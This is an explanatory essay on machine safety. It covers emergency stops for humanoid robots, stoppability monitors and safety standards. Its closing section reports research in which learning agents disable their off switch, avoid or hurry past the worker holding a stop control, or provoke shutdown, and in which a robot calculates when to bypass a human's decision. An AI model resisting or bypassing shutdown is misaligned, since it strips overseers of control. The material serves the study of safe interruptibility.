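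A notice helps most if it specifies which behaviour changed. Suppose the update changed only how the robot handles tall boxes, which it does in 200 of the 10,000 hours, including the one dangerous hour. If she watches for trouble only in those 200 hours, with the original detection and false-alarm rates, she makes on average 0.9 justified stops and 2 nuisance stops, so 31% are justified. But if the update also changed something the notice leaves out, she won't be watching for any danger it causes in the other 9,800 hours.

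### Change notices at the start of a shift

How the plant presents a change seems to matter a great deal. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a simple game character that collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava. The character received an update after each of five rounds, and most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them.

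When the update had made the character worse overall, people who watched the two versions on the board where their scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who watched the versions on the board they had just been correcting chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. The experimenters had told everyone that updates could make things worse, but many participants still seem to have assumed that a new version was an improvement. Both groups were about equally satisfied, so a plant can't tell whether its briefings work by asking whether people liked them.

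Another group received only a text message about the update. They got the new version automatically, so the experiment does not show whether a written notice helps people reject a bad update.

For the palletising robot, the equivalent would be a short video of the old and new paths with the boxes that make them differ most, plus the old and new stopping times. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that people who oversee a system need to understand how it responds to different kinds of change. They can't learn this from a version number alone. Finding those boxes is harder than finding the most revealing board in a small game. The manufacturer is best placed to do it because it can run both versions in simulation.

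Notices also become less effective with repetition. Railways have long used pedals and buttons that drivers must press regularly to show they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) notes that drivers learn to operate these automatically, even when they are no longer properly aware of the situation. An operator who has to tap "I have read the changes" at six every morning will probably learn to tap it without reading them, especially if most of the changes don't affect her.

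### Machines that announce what they will do

Of all the remedies, having the robot project its next path onto the floor deals most directly with an operator's out-of-date knowledge. The projection is a better guide than her memory. If the light falls where she is standing, she can step back without knowing anything about last week's version of the robot.

The evidence on whether a person can tell is indirect. In *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023), 22 people collected diamonds in a game alongside a virtual robot. They hesitated less before reaching for a diamond when the robot was easy to predict than when it kept reacting to them. The robot announced nothing. Hesitating less is safer only if the person predicts the robot correctly.

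An announcement also comes from the controller that may be at fault. Uber's car could have displayed its planned path accurately and still shown no sign of a collision, because the software had not predicted that the pedestrian would cross that path. The display would also have to appear several seconds before the movement to give people time to respond.

### Retraining people after each update

Participants in the programming study caught 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Dissanayake and colleagues gave everyone this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than feedback. Still, a plant could try something similar by staging harmless faults and telling operators which ones they had missed. This would also give operators experience with events that otherwise almost never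 happen.

After the Tempe crash, Uber gave operators at least 30 hours of instruction before they could operate a test car. It put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB says only that the second operator and the cameras "begin" to address the problem, and gives no figures for how much they helped.

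Training is practical for a few large updates a year. For a robot that receives a new model every night, a half-hour session each morning would take up 6% of an eight-hour shift, and what people learned would be out of date by the next day.

### Limits on how fast behaviour may change

The alternative is to make the machine change in ways people can keep up with. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Ordinary retraining can score badly. When they retrained a model for predicting hospital deaths on more data, it improved overall but scored only 0.40.

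They propose adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L_c = L + λ_c × D

Here L is the ordinary measure of error, D counts errors in cases that the old version got right, and λ_c sets how much those errors count. In their tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one reduced accuracy more. The tests involved predictions about hospital patients, borrowers and criminal offenders, so a robot would need its own version of the score, such as a measure of how far each new path strays from the old one.

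The plant has to limit how far the robot's behaviour may move from the audited version in total, as well as how much each update may change it. A robot that speeds up by 1.8% in each of ten updates ends up about 20% faster, the same increase the palletising robot made over a single weekend. The operator noticed the weekend change, but she may get used to each of ten small ones in turn and never feel uneasy.

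## When stopping the machine is itself dangerous

Even when the operator presses the emergency stop in time, cutting the power can injure someone if the machine needs power to stay upright. A walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the operator was trying to protect. A conveyor doesn't have this problem, because its rollers coast to rest and stay there during the repair.

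A machine's safe state is the condition that an emergency stop should put it in and keep it in, so that it no longer endangers anyone. The conveyor needs nothing to maintain its safe state, since its rollers stay still even if the power supply, computer and software all fail. A two-legged robot has to keep measuring its tilt and correcting it with its leg motors just to stand, so its safe state lasts only while the battery, sensors, software and motors all work.

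### The fail-passive gap

The fail-passive assumption behind the safety standards does not hold for a two-legged robot, a problem Ding and colleagues call the "fail-passive gap". In their August 2026 study, they surrounded a humanoid with certified safety equipment to find where the usual assessment methods stop working.

The robot was a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid a little over 1.2 metres tall. It moved a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor, in a workspace of about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closed off most of the sides, and a light curtain guarded the open one. As in an ordinary robot cell, a broken beam or a pressed button sent a signal to a fail-safe controller. The controller then sent a radio message instead of opening contactors to cut the power. A program on the robot's computer received the message and sent the walking software a command to halt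 and stand still.

An assessor can use established methods to evaluate everything up to the radio message. After that, the chain relies on the robot's computer, which is not safety-rated, and on balancing software whose rate of dangerous failure nobody has established. No standard for humanoids includes a method for determining that rate. The complete chain therefore has no established failure rate, and Ding and colleagues claim no performance level for it.

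Unlike an ordinary emergency stop, a humanoid's depends on the robot's balancing software. That software may be a learned controller, and retraining it changes the emergency stop.

The stop also fits badly into the existing categories. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to Category 1, in which the machine brakes and then loses power. If the power never goes off, the stop looks more like Category 2, which the standards rule out for emergency stops. They leave the question open because it depends on whether and when the robot cuts its own power. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes one way to shut off the power. Once the robot is standing in a neutral position, people attach it to a support harness and switch it off, which requires them to approach a robot that is still powered and has just had an emergency.

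### Why the moment of the stop matters

A humanoid can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, because it has a wide base. If one foot is in the air, it usually can't freeze safely. It first has to put that foot down at a point where it can stop without falling, which roboticists call a capture point. How quickly the robot can safely stop therefore depends on where it is in its step.

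Stopping too abruptly can also make the robot fall, because the jolt can exceed what its balance control can absorb. The designer has to find the fastest stop that still keeps the robot upright, and that limit changes during each step.

Ding and colleagues worked out how long each stage took, from when the beam was broken to when the robot stopped. They took some of the times from data sheets and settings and measured the others.

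| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module registers the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms normally, at most 192 ms |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a stand | 300–1,000 ms |

They put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which is correct for a normal radio delay. The 192 milliseconds is the limit set by a watchdog, a timer that halts the robot if messages stop arriving. A message that takes that long brings the total to nearly 1.3 seconds, and a person walking at 1,600 mm per second covers another 245 mm in the extra time.

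The team also tested what happens when the radio link fails. They switched off the access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired connection and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to establish a low failure rate. A robot that fell in 22% of such stops would still have about a 5% chance of completing all twelve without falling. The team left stopping distances at different speeds and the frequency of nuisance stops to a later study.

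A robot can still fall after it has come to a stand, because its balancing software can fail, for instance when a sensor drops out or someone bumps into the robot. Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the walking speed to what the robot can recover from and treating a balancing fault as a fall hazard that needs physical protection.

### Stoppability

Engineers who work on self-driving cars use the term "minimum-risk condition" for a safe state that a machine must actively reach. The remaining risk in that state is limited and acceptable, as when a car is parked at the roadside. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the G1, where the condition is standing upright on both feet with the arms in a default position. A fallback controller takes over from the one doing the task and brings the robot to that position.

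They then ask how likely the fallback is to succeed from wherever the robot happens to be. This probability is the stoppability of a state x, where x describes the robot's posture, movement and position:

V(x) = P(the robot reaches the minimum-risk condition within a time limit, with no failure on the way | the fallback starts in state x)

Failures include falls, forbidden collisions and joints pushed past their limits. A stop fails if the robot's elbow hits someone along the way, even if the robot ends up standing. If V(x) is 0.95 for a posture, about five in a hundred stops from it fail. The designer chooses a threshold and counts a state as stoppable if V(x) is above it.

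Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. Their method, called PRISM, works like this:

1. Record the robot doing its task, which here meant taking an object from a conveyor cart, walking to another area and putting it down.
2. Load moments from the recording into a simulator, start the fallback from each, and label the moment safe or unsafe according to what happens.
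3. Train the network to predict the label from the robot's state.
4. Find the stretches where the network makes its worst mistakes, take more samples from similar stretches in new recordings, and train it again.

The simulator is essential because each label requires a complete stop, and on a real robot some of those stops would end in a crash.

After 17 rounds in simulation, the monitor recognised 87.9% of unsafe states and 94.3% of safe ones. A network trained on about the same number of evenly spaced samples recognised 78.3% of the unsafe states. One trained on 71% more samples recognised 89.2%, slightly more than PRISM, so PRISM's advantage is that it needs less data.

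For the physical robot, Sun and colleagues trained the monitor on 33 recorded runs and tested it on five others. It correctly classified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. The labels still came from simulated stops, so the test shows how well the monitor works on real movements, but not whether the real robot would have stayed upright if stopped.

In evenly spaced samples, the robot's emergency stop was unsafe at about 28% of moments in the simulated runs and 35% in the real ones, usually because an arm hit something during the stop while the legs stood still. The fallback took no account of the surroundings. One that first pulled the arms back from the conveyor might do more good than a better monitor.

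Suppose that 350 of every 1,000 moments are unsafe. With the accuracy it had in the five real runs, the monitor would warn about 329 of them and miss 21. It would also give 195 false warnings among the 650 safe moments. A robot that halted at every warning would get very little work done.

For now, the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute describes PRISM as a monitor for a human operator. That conflicts with the rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing an emergency stop. An operator who sees a colleague in danger and a light that means "unsafe to stop" has about a second to weigh them. Sun and colleagues also propose that the robot use the estimate itself, starting the fallback before it enters a state from which stopping is unsafe. That would be better, but it works only if the warning comes early enough, and accuracy at individual moments doesn't measure how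 early it comes.

The monitor's accuracy also depends on the floor. When Sun and colleagues raised the friction in the simulator, the share of unsafe states it detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, so it missed more than twice as many. On a grippier floor, the feet slide less during a hard stop, and the robot's momentum tips it over the edges of its feet. Rubber matting laid to keep workers from slipping could therefore make robots more likely to fall. Changing the joint damping and motor settings made almost no difference to the monitor's detection rate.

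### Does 99% accuracy meet SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues made the monitor more cautious, and in simulation it then recognised 99.38% of unsafe states but only 62.05% of safe ones. They argue that reliability above 99% satisfies SIL 2, the middle of the three safety integrity levels for machinery.

A percentage alone doesn't establish SIL 2, at least by the definition that applies to machines. IEC 62061 defines SIL 2 as between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and a percentage can't be converted into an hourly rate without knowing how often the function is needed.

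Assume that the robot receives one stop command per eight-hour shift, at a random moment. Assume also that 30% of moments would be unsafe without the monitor, and that the monitor keeps the robot out of every unsafe state it recognises. The rate of stops that go wrong is then

0.30 × 0.0062 / 8 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

That is one bad stop in about 4,300 hours, while SIL 2 allows at most one in a million hours. The robot would meet that limit only if it received a stop command no more than about once every 1,900 hours, which is roughly a working year.

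The 99% may come from a different part of functional safety. IEC 61508, the general standard, rates systems that are called on to act no more than once a year by the share of those demands on which they fail. For these systems, SIL 2 does mean failing on between 0.1% and 1% of demands. This measure suits a relief valve on a tank better than a monitor that continuously judges a moving robot. A safety integrity level also sets requirements for the hardware and for preventing design errors, which no accuracy score can meet.

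The later Siemens study, which shares three authors (Ding, Cui and Wang) with the PRISM paper, gives the better account of what PRISM achieves. It says that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself supply a failure rate that an assessor could certify.

### What a learned change does to the stop

Whether a robot can stop safely from a given state depends on the fallback controller and the surroundings. It doesn't depend on the task policy, the learned controller that does the robot's ordinary work, because the fallback controls the robot during an emergency stop. One might conclude that retraining the task policy leaves the emergency stop as safe as before.

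The trouble is that the task policy determines which states the robot gets into. If p(x) is the share of time it spends in state x, the chance that a stop at a random moment fails is

P(failed stop) = Σ p(x) × (1 − V(x))

Suppose a robot's stoppability is 0.999 in ordinary postures and 0.9 when it leans far over the conveyor. The audited version leans that far 1% of the time, so about 0.2% of stops fail. An update then teaches the robot to reach further instead of taking an extra step, and it leans that far 10% of the time. About 1.1% of stops now fail, more than five times as many, even though the stoppability of each posture hasn't changed.

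That calculation assumes that V(x) is known for the new postures. PRISM's monitor learns from the states that one task policy produces. If an updated policy twists the body in a way that never occurred in the recordings, the network still gives an estimate, but nobody has tested how accurate it is. The friction test shows how much accuracy can drop outside the training conditions, even when the robot is doing the same task.

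Retraining the fallback is worse, because it changes V(x) everywhere and makes all the old labels unreliable. The simplest precaution is to freeze the fallback and keep it out of fleet updates. Before releasing an update, a manufacturer can then run the new task policy in simulation, start the frozen fallback from thousands of points in those runs, and compare the share of stops that fail with the audited figure. The results would be only as accurate as the simulator's model of each customer's floor.

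### How far away the light curtain has to be

An update can also make the stop slower without making it fail. The formula used so far for the distance to a light curtain, S = K × T + C, reflects an older edition of ISO 13855. The current edition dates from November 2024. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, the formula is now

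S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is still 1,600 mm per second for a walking person, and T is still the time from detection until the danger has ended. D_DS replaces C as the allowance for reaching past the safeguard, and Z allows for factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes.

With the Siemens robot's worst-case stopping time of 1.1 seconds, K × T is 1,760 mm, already longer than the short side of its workspace. If a retrained balancing policy needs 1.6 seconds to bring the robot to a standstill, K × T grows to 2,560 mm. The light curtain would then be 800 mm too close, and nobody would notice until someone timed a stop with a stopwatch or camera.

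T is harder to measure for a walking robot than for an arm bolted to the floor. Pilz explains that the installer uses the highest of ten measurements, but a walking robot's slowest stop may occur only in one part of its step. If that part takes up 10% of the time, ten stops at random moments have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing it. The tester should therefore trigger stops at the worst point in the step, and has to find that point again after an update changes the gait.

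A walking robot can also approach the curtain while it is stopping, so for moving machines the new edition adds a term for how far the hazard travels. If the robot walks towards the curtain at one metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows evenly for one second, it travels 600 mm before it stops. If it slows for 1.5 seconds instead, it travels 850 mm, which is 250 mm further. The update has then made the curtain 1,050 mm too close (800 + 250).

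None of this covers a robot that topples. ISO excludes "gravity falls" and failures of a machine's mechanical parts from the standard, and the formula has no term for how far a toppling robot can reach. A robot 1.2 metres tall can hit someone standing about 1.2 metres from its feet.

### Loads and running processes

Machines with a stable base can also be dangerous to stop. In *Handling change during operation*, guidance published by the University of York, Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues describe a robot whose safety rules halted it whenever a person did something unexpected. They observed the most dangerous situations during and after these halts, most of which followed harmless movements by people in the shared workspace.

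The worst stops were those that required someone to reset the whole cell and restart the cycle, because the robot might be holding a load over a place where people could walk. Fogliazza and colleagues give no counts, and they report that the rules were restrictive enough to prevent harm to the operator. Still, their finding means that a nuisance stop can create a hazard as well as waste time. The earlier estimate of 100 nuisance stops in 10,000 hours is more worrying if each stop leaves a load hanging over a walkway.

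A load makes a humanoid's fallback harder. The G1's fallback moves the arms to a default position, which works with empty hands. If the robot is holding a heavy bin, it has to put the bin down, drop it or keep holding it while it balances. Ding and colleagues note that stopping in the middle of handling can leave a workpiece in an unknown condition, even one as small as a one-inch cube.

In continuous processes, the danger often comes from something that keeps going after the machinery stops. For example, a tank might hold 2,000 kg of a watery mixture whose reaction gives off 50 kilowatts of heat, which a cooling circuit removes as fast as it is produced. If an emergency stop switches off everything, including the cooling pump, the mixture warms by about 0.36 °C a minute and is 10 °C hotter after 28 minutes. Many reactions run roughly twice as fast for each 10 °C rise, so the next 10 °C takes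 less time. The emergency stop should cut the feed and the heating but leave the cooling and the stirrer running.

Designers of such plants have long known this, but a learned controller can shorten the time available to respond. If the plant produces more with the reaction at 75 kilowatts, the controller may start running it at that level. Nothing looks wrong in normal operation, because the cooling can just keep up. But after a cooling failure the mixture now takes less than 19 minutes to warm by 10 °C, so an emergency procedure written for 28 minutes allows too much time.

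### The Cruise collision

The best-documented case of a fallback causing harm occurred in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

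Pulling over is normally right, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The fallback did what its designers intended for a minor side impact, but it harmed her because the software's estimate of the situation was wrong. In terms of stoppability, V(x) was high for the estimated state and very low for the actual one. No monitor can correct for a person under the car if the state it receives doesn't include her. The following month, Cruise recalled the software on its fleet of 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after such a collision.

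A humanoid must not simply freeze, but the Cruise car should have, because it was already in a state it could hold without power. A machine in such a state, including a warehouse cart, should stay still after touching a person until someone has looked at it. EU machinery law lets a remote supervisor send a cart to a safe position, but a cart that has trapped somebody's foot should not move, and the supervisor may not be able to see the foot on camera.

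A humanoid has no such default. If it has knocked somebody down and is standing over them, cutting the power may make it fall on them, and it may step on them if it moves away. Standing still keeps them safe only as long as the robot keeps its balance.

### The missing standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, *Robotics* (ISO 25785-1), for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 and should take three years. The standard would then be published in about mid-2028, eighteen months after the EU's machinery law begins to apply.

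The standard will be a "type-C" standard, which covers a particular kind of machine, and its requirements will override general ones, such as the light-curtain formula, where the two differ. It could therefore set its own rules for gait phase and falls. The published scope excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal, and leaves the integration of robots into a workplace to a second part of the standard. It doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether manufacturers will have to repeat the stopping tests after each update.

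Manufacturers play a large part in the drafting. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) lists an employee of Boston Dynamics and one of Agility Robotics among the three leaders of the American delegation. Manufacturers know more than anyone about how these robots fall, but they also have to sell robots that meet the requirements they help draft.

Others are working on the same problem. A study by IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, identifies stability as the critical bottleneck and the area where the field most urgently needs performance measures and validation methods. China's industry ministry has proposed at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, some on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

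### What manufacturers do now

The most detailed public account is *Built for the Real World*, from Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, a humanoid that moves bins in warehouses. The third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell when the two had trouble communicating.

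The next version carried a separate safety controller on board, which could step in when the main software made a mistake. It also had a Category 1 stop for emergencies and lost connections, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling (heise online, *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*). The customer's staff could intervene with a handheld control. The company still judged that these measures couldn't guarantee people's safety, and put every robot it deployed behind physical barriers.

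Barriers address the fail-passive gap well. If nobody is within reach, a fall damages only the robot, so a certified failure rate for the balancing software matters much less. But barriers take up space, and a robot behind them can't do jobs that require it to work among people.

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision, and gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, adds that a person will be able to halt the robot with a handheld stop control from FORT Robotics, and that the robot ships in 2027.

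A robot that sits down has less far to fall, and if it can stay seated without power, it has a safe state like the conveyor's. Sitting down takes longer than freezing and still depends on the balancing software, so the light curtain or its equivalent has to allow for the whole movement. Neither account covers how long Digit 5 takes to sit down, or whether it can do so while carrying its maximum load of about 23 kilograms.

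The company's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, this would only rule out a rate above about one such failure per 22,000 hours. The robots were also earlier models working behind barriers.

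## How a learning machine can adapt to being stopped

An emergency stop can change how a machine behaves afterwards if the machine learns from the work that the stop interrupted. A robot that people often halt in one aisle may start to avoid the aisle, hurry through it or keep away from the person with the stop control. This can happen if being stopped lowers the score it learns from, even if it has no goal of resisting people.

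### How a stop becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a machine gradually learns to choose the actions that have brought it more reward. Suppose a picking robot gets one point for each item it delivers. A worker in aisle 7 carries a handheld emergency stop, and the robot gets nothing for a trip she stops. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of trip | Points if nobody stops it | Share of trips stopped | Average points |
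|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle 7 at normal speed | 10 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Aisle 7 in a hurry, dropping one item | 9 | 20% | 7.2 |
| Aisle 7, keeping well away from the worker | 8 | 5% | 7.6 |
| Aisle 3 | 7 | 0% | 7.0 |

The stops turn normal speed in aisle 7 from the robot's best choice into its worst. A robot that can detect the worker learns to keep away from her, while one that can't learns to hurry, because it then spends less time where she can see it. If a speed limit prevents the second robot from hurrying, it moves to aisle 3 instead.

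This can happen quickly. Many learning methods store an estimate Q of what each action is worth, and after each trip they move it part of the way towards the result:

new Q = old Q + α × (result − old Q)

With α = 0.1 and an estimate of 10 for normal speed, one stopped trip lowers the estimate to 9 and a second lowers it to 8.1, which is below the 9 points for hurrying. Two stops in a row could make the robot speed up past a worker who was probably trying to slow it down. After that it rarely travels at normal speed, so the low estimate may persist long after the worker has changed jobs.

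A robot can also learn to get itself stopped. If it loses points for dropped items and averages −3 in a cluttered aisle, a stop that ends the trip at zero improves its score. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed. The theorems concern idealised agents, but the picking robot shows that a very simple learner can have both incentives.

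### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. Outdoor trips then earn 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners value the outdoor work more.

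Their solution is to treat the stop as a temporary replacement of the robot's own choice, and not as an event in its surroundings:

what the robot does = θI × (stop policy) + (1 − θI) × (its own policy)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the stop policy might be to stand still. I is 1 when someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the robot follows the stop policy when the button has been pressed.

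The robot's own policy is safely interruptible if it still approaches the best behaviour for a world without stops, whatever the pattern of stops and the stop policy. θ, the probability that the robot obeys a press, must be able to rise towards 1 as the robot learns, so that in the long run it obeys every press. The definition concerns only what the robot learns, so a safely interruptible robot can still be dangerous.

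Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this point. Split the trip through aisle 7 into two steps, in which the robot enters at normal speed and then picks items worth 10 points. In 40% of trips, the stop replaces "pick" with "stand still", which is worth nothing. Both methods work out the value of entering from the step that follows:

- Q-learning uses the best action available next, so entering is worth max(10, 0) = 10.
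- Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, so entering is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

The Q-learning robot keeps choosing normal speed however often the worker stops it, while the Sarsa robot learns to do something else. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this difference holds in general. They also fix Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action the stop imposed.

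All this depends on how the software records the stop. If it records that the robot stood still, the value of picking stays at 10. If it records that the robot picked and received nothing, the value falls to 6, and Q-learning avoids the aisle too. A robot could easily produce the second record, because the controller issues a command and a separate circuit cuts the motor's power.

The proof also assumes that the robot keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely, and that it can recover from any mistake. But if a worker always stops the robot at the same corner, it never learns what lies beyond. It also can't undo an injury to a person.

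To get round the second problem, Orseau and Armstrong let the robot ignore some presses. In one of their schedules, the probability that the robot obeys a press is θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n counts its visits to a situation and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, the robot has a 10% chance of ignoring a press on its hundredth visit and a 1% chance on its ten-thousandth, but an emergency stop is not allowed to ignore any.

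*Enter the Matrix* (2017) also objects that the method depends on a slow enough schedule. The paper proposes switching the stopped robot's inputs to a simulation in which the robot appears to keep working and earning reward. The robot then loses nothing by being stopped, but it learns from invented data during the stop. A plant would probably do better to have the robot obey every press of the stop button and collect the missing experience in an empty test area, even though this gives up the formal guarantee.

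### The price of ignoring stops

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained several kinds of learner in a small grid world where the learner could disable its own off switch. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the switch alone, but ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. Evolution strategies try many variants of a controller and favour those with the highest total reward. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods of this kind could easily be made safely interruptible.

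In a second grid world, the learner could get a small reward by drinking whisky, which then made many of its moves random. The learner drank the whisky under the two training methods that had led it to leave the off switch alone, and avoided it under the two that had led it to disable the switch. A learner that ignores every difference between the move it chooses and what happens also ignores damage to itself. An arm trained this way might never learn that a certain movement wears out its gearbox.

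Langlois and Everitt conclude that a learner can get both cases right only if the designer can choose which interventions count as overrides and which count as consequences of the learner's own actions. Planned shutdowns need separate treatment. A robot that switches off at two every morning should learn to put its load down first, but a robot trained to ignore all stops would not do so.

### When other machines learn from the stop

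*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that stopping one machine can bias what the others learn. It gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The front car's passenger often brakes, but not when the car behind is very close. The rear car learns to follow too closely because that keeps both cars moving fast, and the front car's passenger becomes afraid to use the brake, even though it still works.

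The same can happen with two robots that pass boxes to each other. Suppose robot A earns a point for each box that gets through. Handing a box directly to robot B works 90% of the time, and putting it on the conveyor works 70%. If workers stop B during half of the handovers, the success rate of handovers falls to 45%, and A switches to the conveyor. Q-learning doesn't prevent this, because nobody overrode A, and A has recorded only that handovers often fail.

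El Mhamdi and colleagues define safe interruptibility for a group of machines by two requirements. Stops must not end exploration, and what a machine learns from an action in a given situation must not depend on how often people stop any of the machines. Machines that observe each other's actions can meet both requirements with ordinary Q-learning. Machines that see only their own actions need an addition to Q-learning: each must receive a signal whenever anyone stops any machine, and leave those steps out of its learning.

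Discarding every step in which any robot was stopped can lose a lot of data. If people stop each of 50 robots in 1% of steps, independently of one another, only about 61% of steps remain (0.99⁵⁰). With 200 robots, about 13% remain. A plant could lose less data by sharing the stop signal only among robots that affect one another's work. The proofs cover learners that store their values in a table, but most modern robots use neural networks, which may give too much weight to the situations that stops put them in.

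Leaving interrupted steps out of the data can mislead a learner. Suppose a robot hits a shelf on 10 of 100 trips, and a worker stops it each time. Deleting those trips leaves 90 trips with no collisions. If she stopped 10 trips at random instead, about 9 of the remaining 90 would include a collision, and the rate would still be about 10%. The proof by El Mhamdi and colleagues requires stops like these random ones, whose likelihood doesn't depend on the result of the action, but people usually press an emergency stop because of what the machine has just done.

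### The off-switch game

A robot can also learn from a stop that it was about to do harm. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when this information gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch working. Their robot tries to serve a person's interests but is unsure whether a particular action would help or harm her. It can bypass the switch and act, switch itself off, or wait for her decision.

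Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfect judge is never worse than acting immediately or switching off.

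If she makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4 this equals 2, and waiting no longer pays. A more confident robot tolerates fewer errors:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
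| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When a good action would help as much as a bad one would harm, the robot does better by waiting for a person's decision only if she is wrong less often than the robot would be by just acting. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But retraining might raise the robot's confidence that its action is good from 60% to 99% without improving its judgement. A person who errs 5% of the time would still be worth listening to, but the robot would now calculate that it should bypass her.

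Whether a robot gains by waiting for the operator also depends on how heavily its score counts harm. In the earlier calculation, one hour in 10,000 is dangerous, and the operator stops 90% of the dangerous hours and 1% of the safe ones. If a safe hour's work earns 10 points and a stop loses the whole hour, waiting for her raises the robot's expected score only if a dangerous hour counts as a loss of more than about 1,100 points. An injury is surely worse than losing 110 hours of work, but a robot that earns points only for items loses none for an injury.

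Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that a robot might not value the information it would get by asking. Some reasonable decision rules give extra weight to the worst case, and a robot that follows one may prefer not to learn something that could mislead it. The robot may also misunderstand the answer. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant is 90% sure that its owner wants a certain hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. By the same arithmetic, asking is no longer better than booking at once if the assistant mishears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, slightly more than 1% of the time.

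Even a perfectly rational person may not know everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that knows which operating system a piece of code suits, while only the user knows which one the computer runs. If the assistant always asks the user before running code, the result is worth 1 on average. If it runs the older type of code without asking and asks only about the newer type, the result is worth 1.75, because the older code does little harm on the wrong system. In a factory, a robot may similarly measure the forces in its joints while the operator sees where people are standing.

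If the person knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always defer to her without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that telling her only part of what she lacks can make the machine defer less. They also note that the original result requires human feedback to be free. In the example with a 60% chance of success, asking her isn't worthwhile if it loses more than 4 points of production, even if she is a perfect judge.

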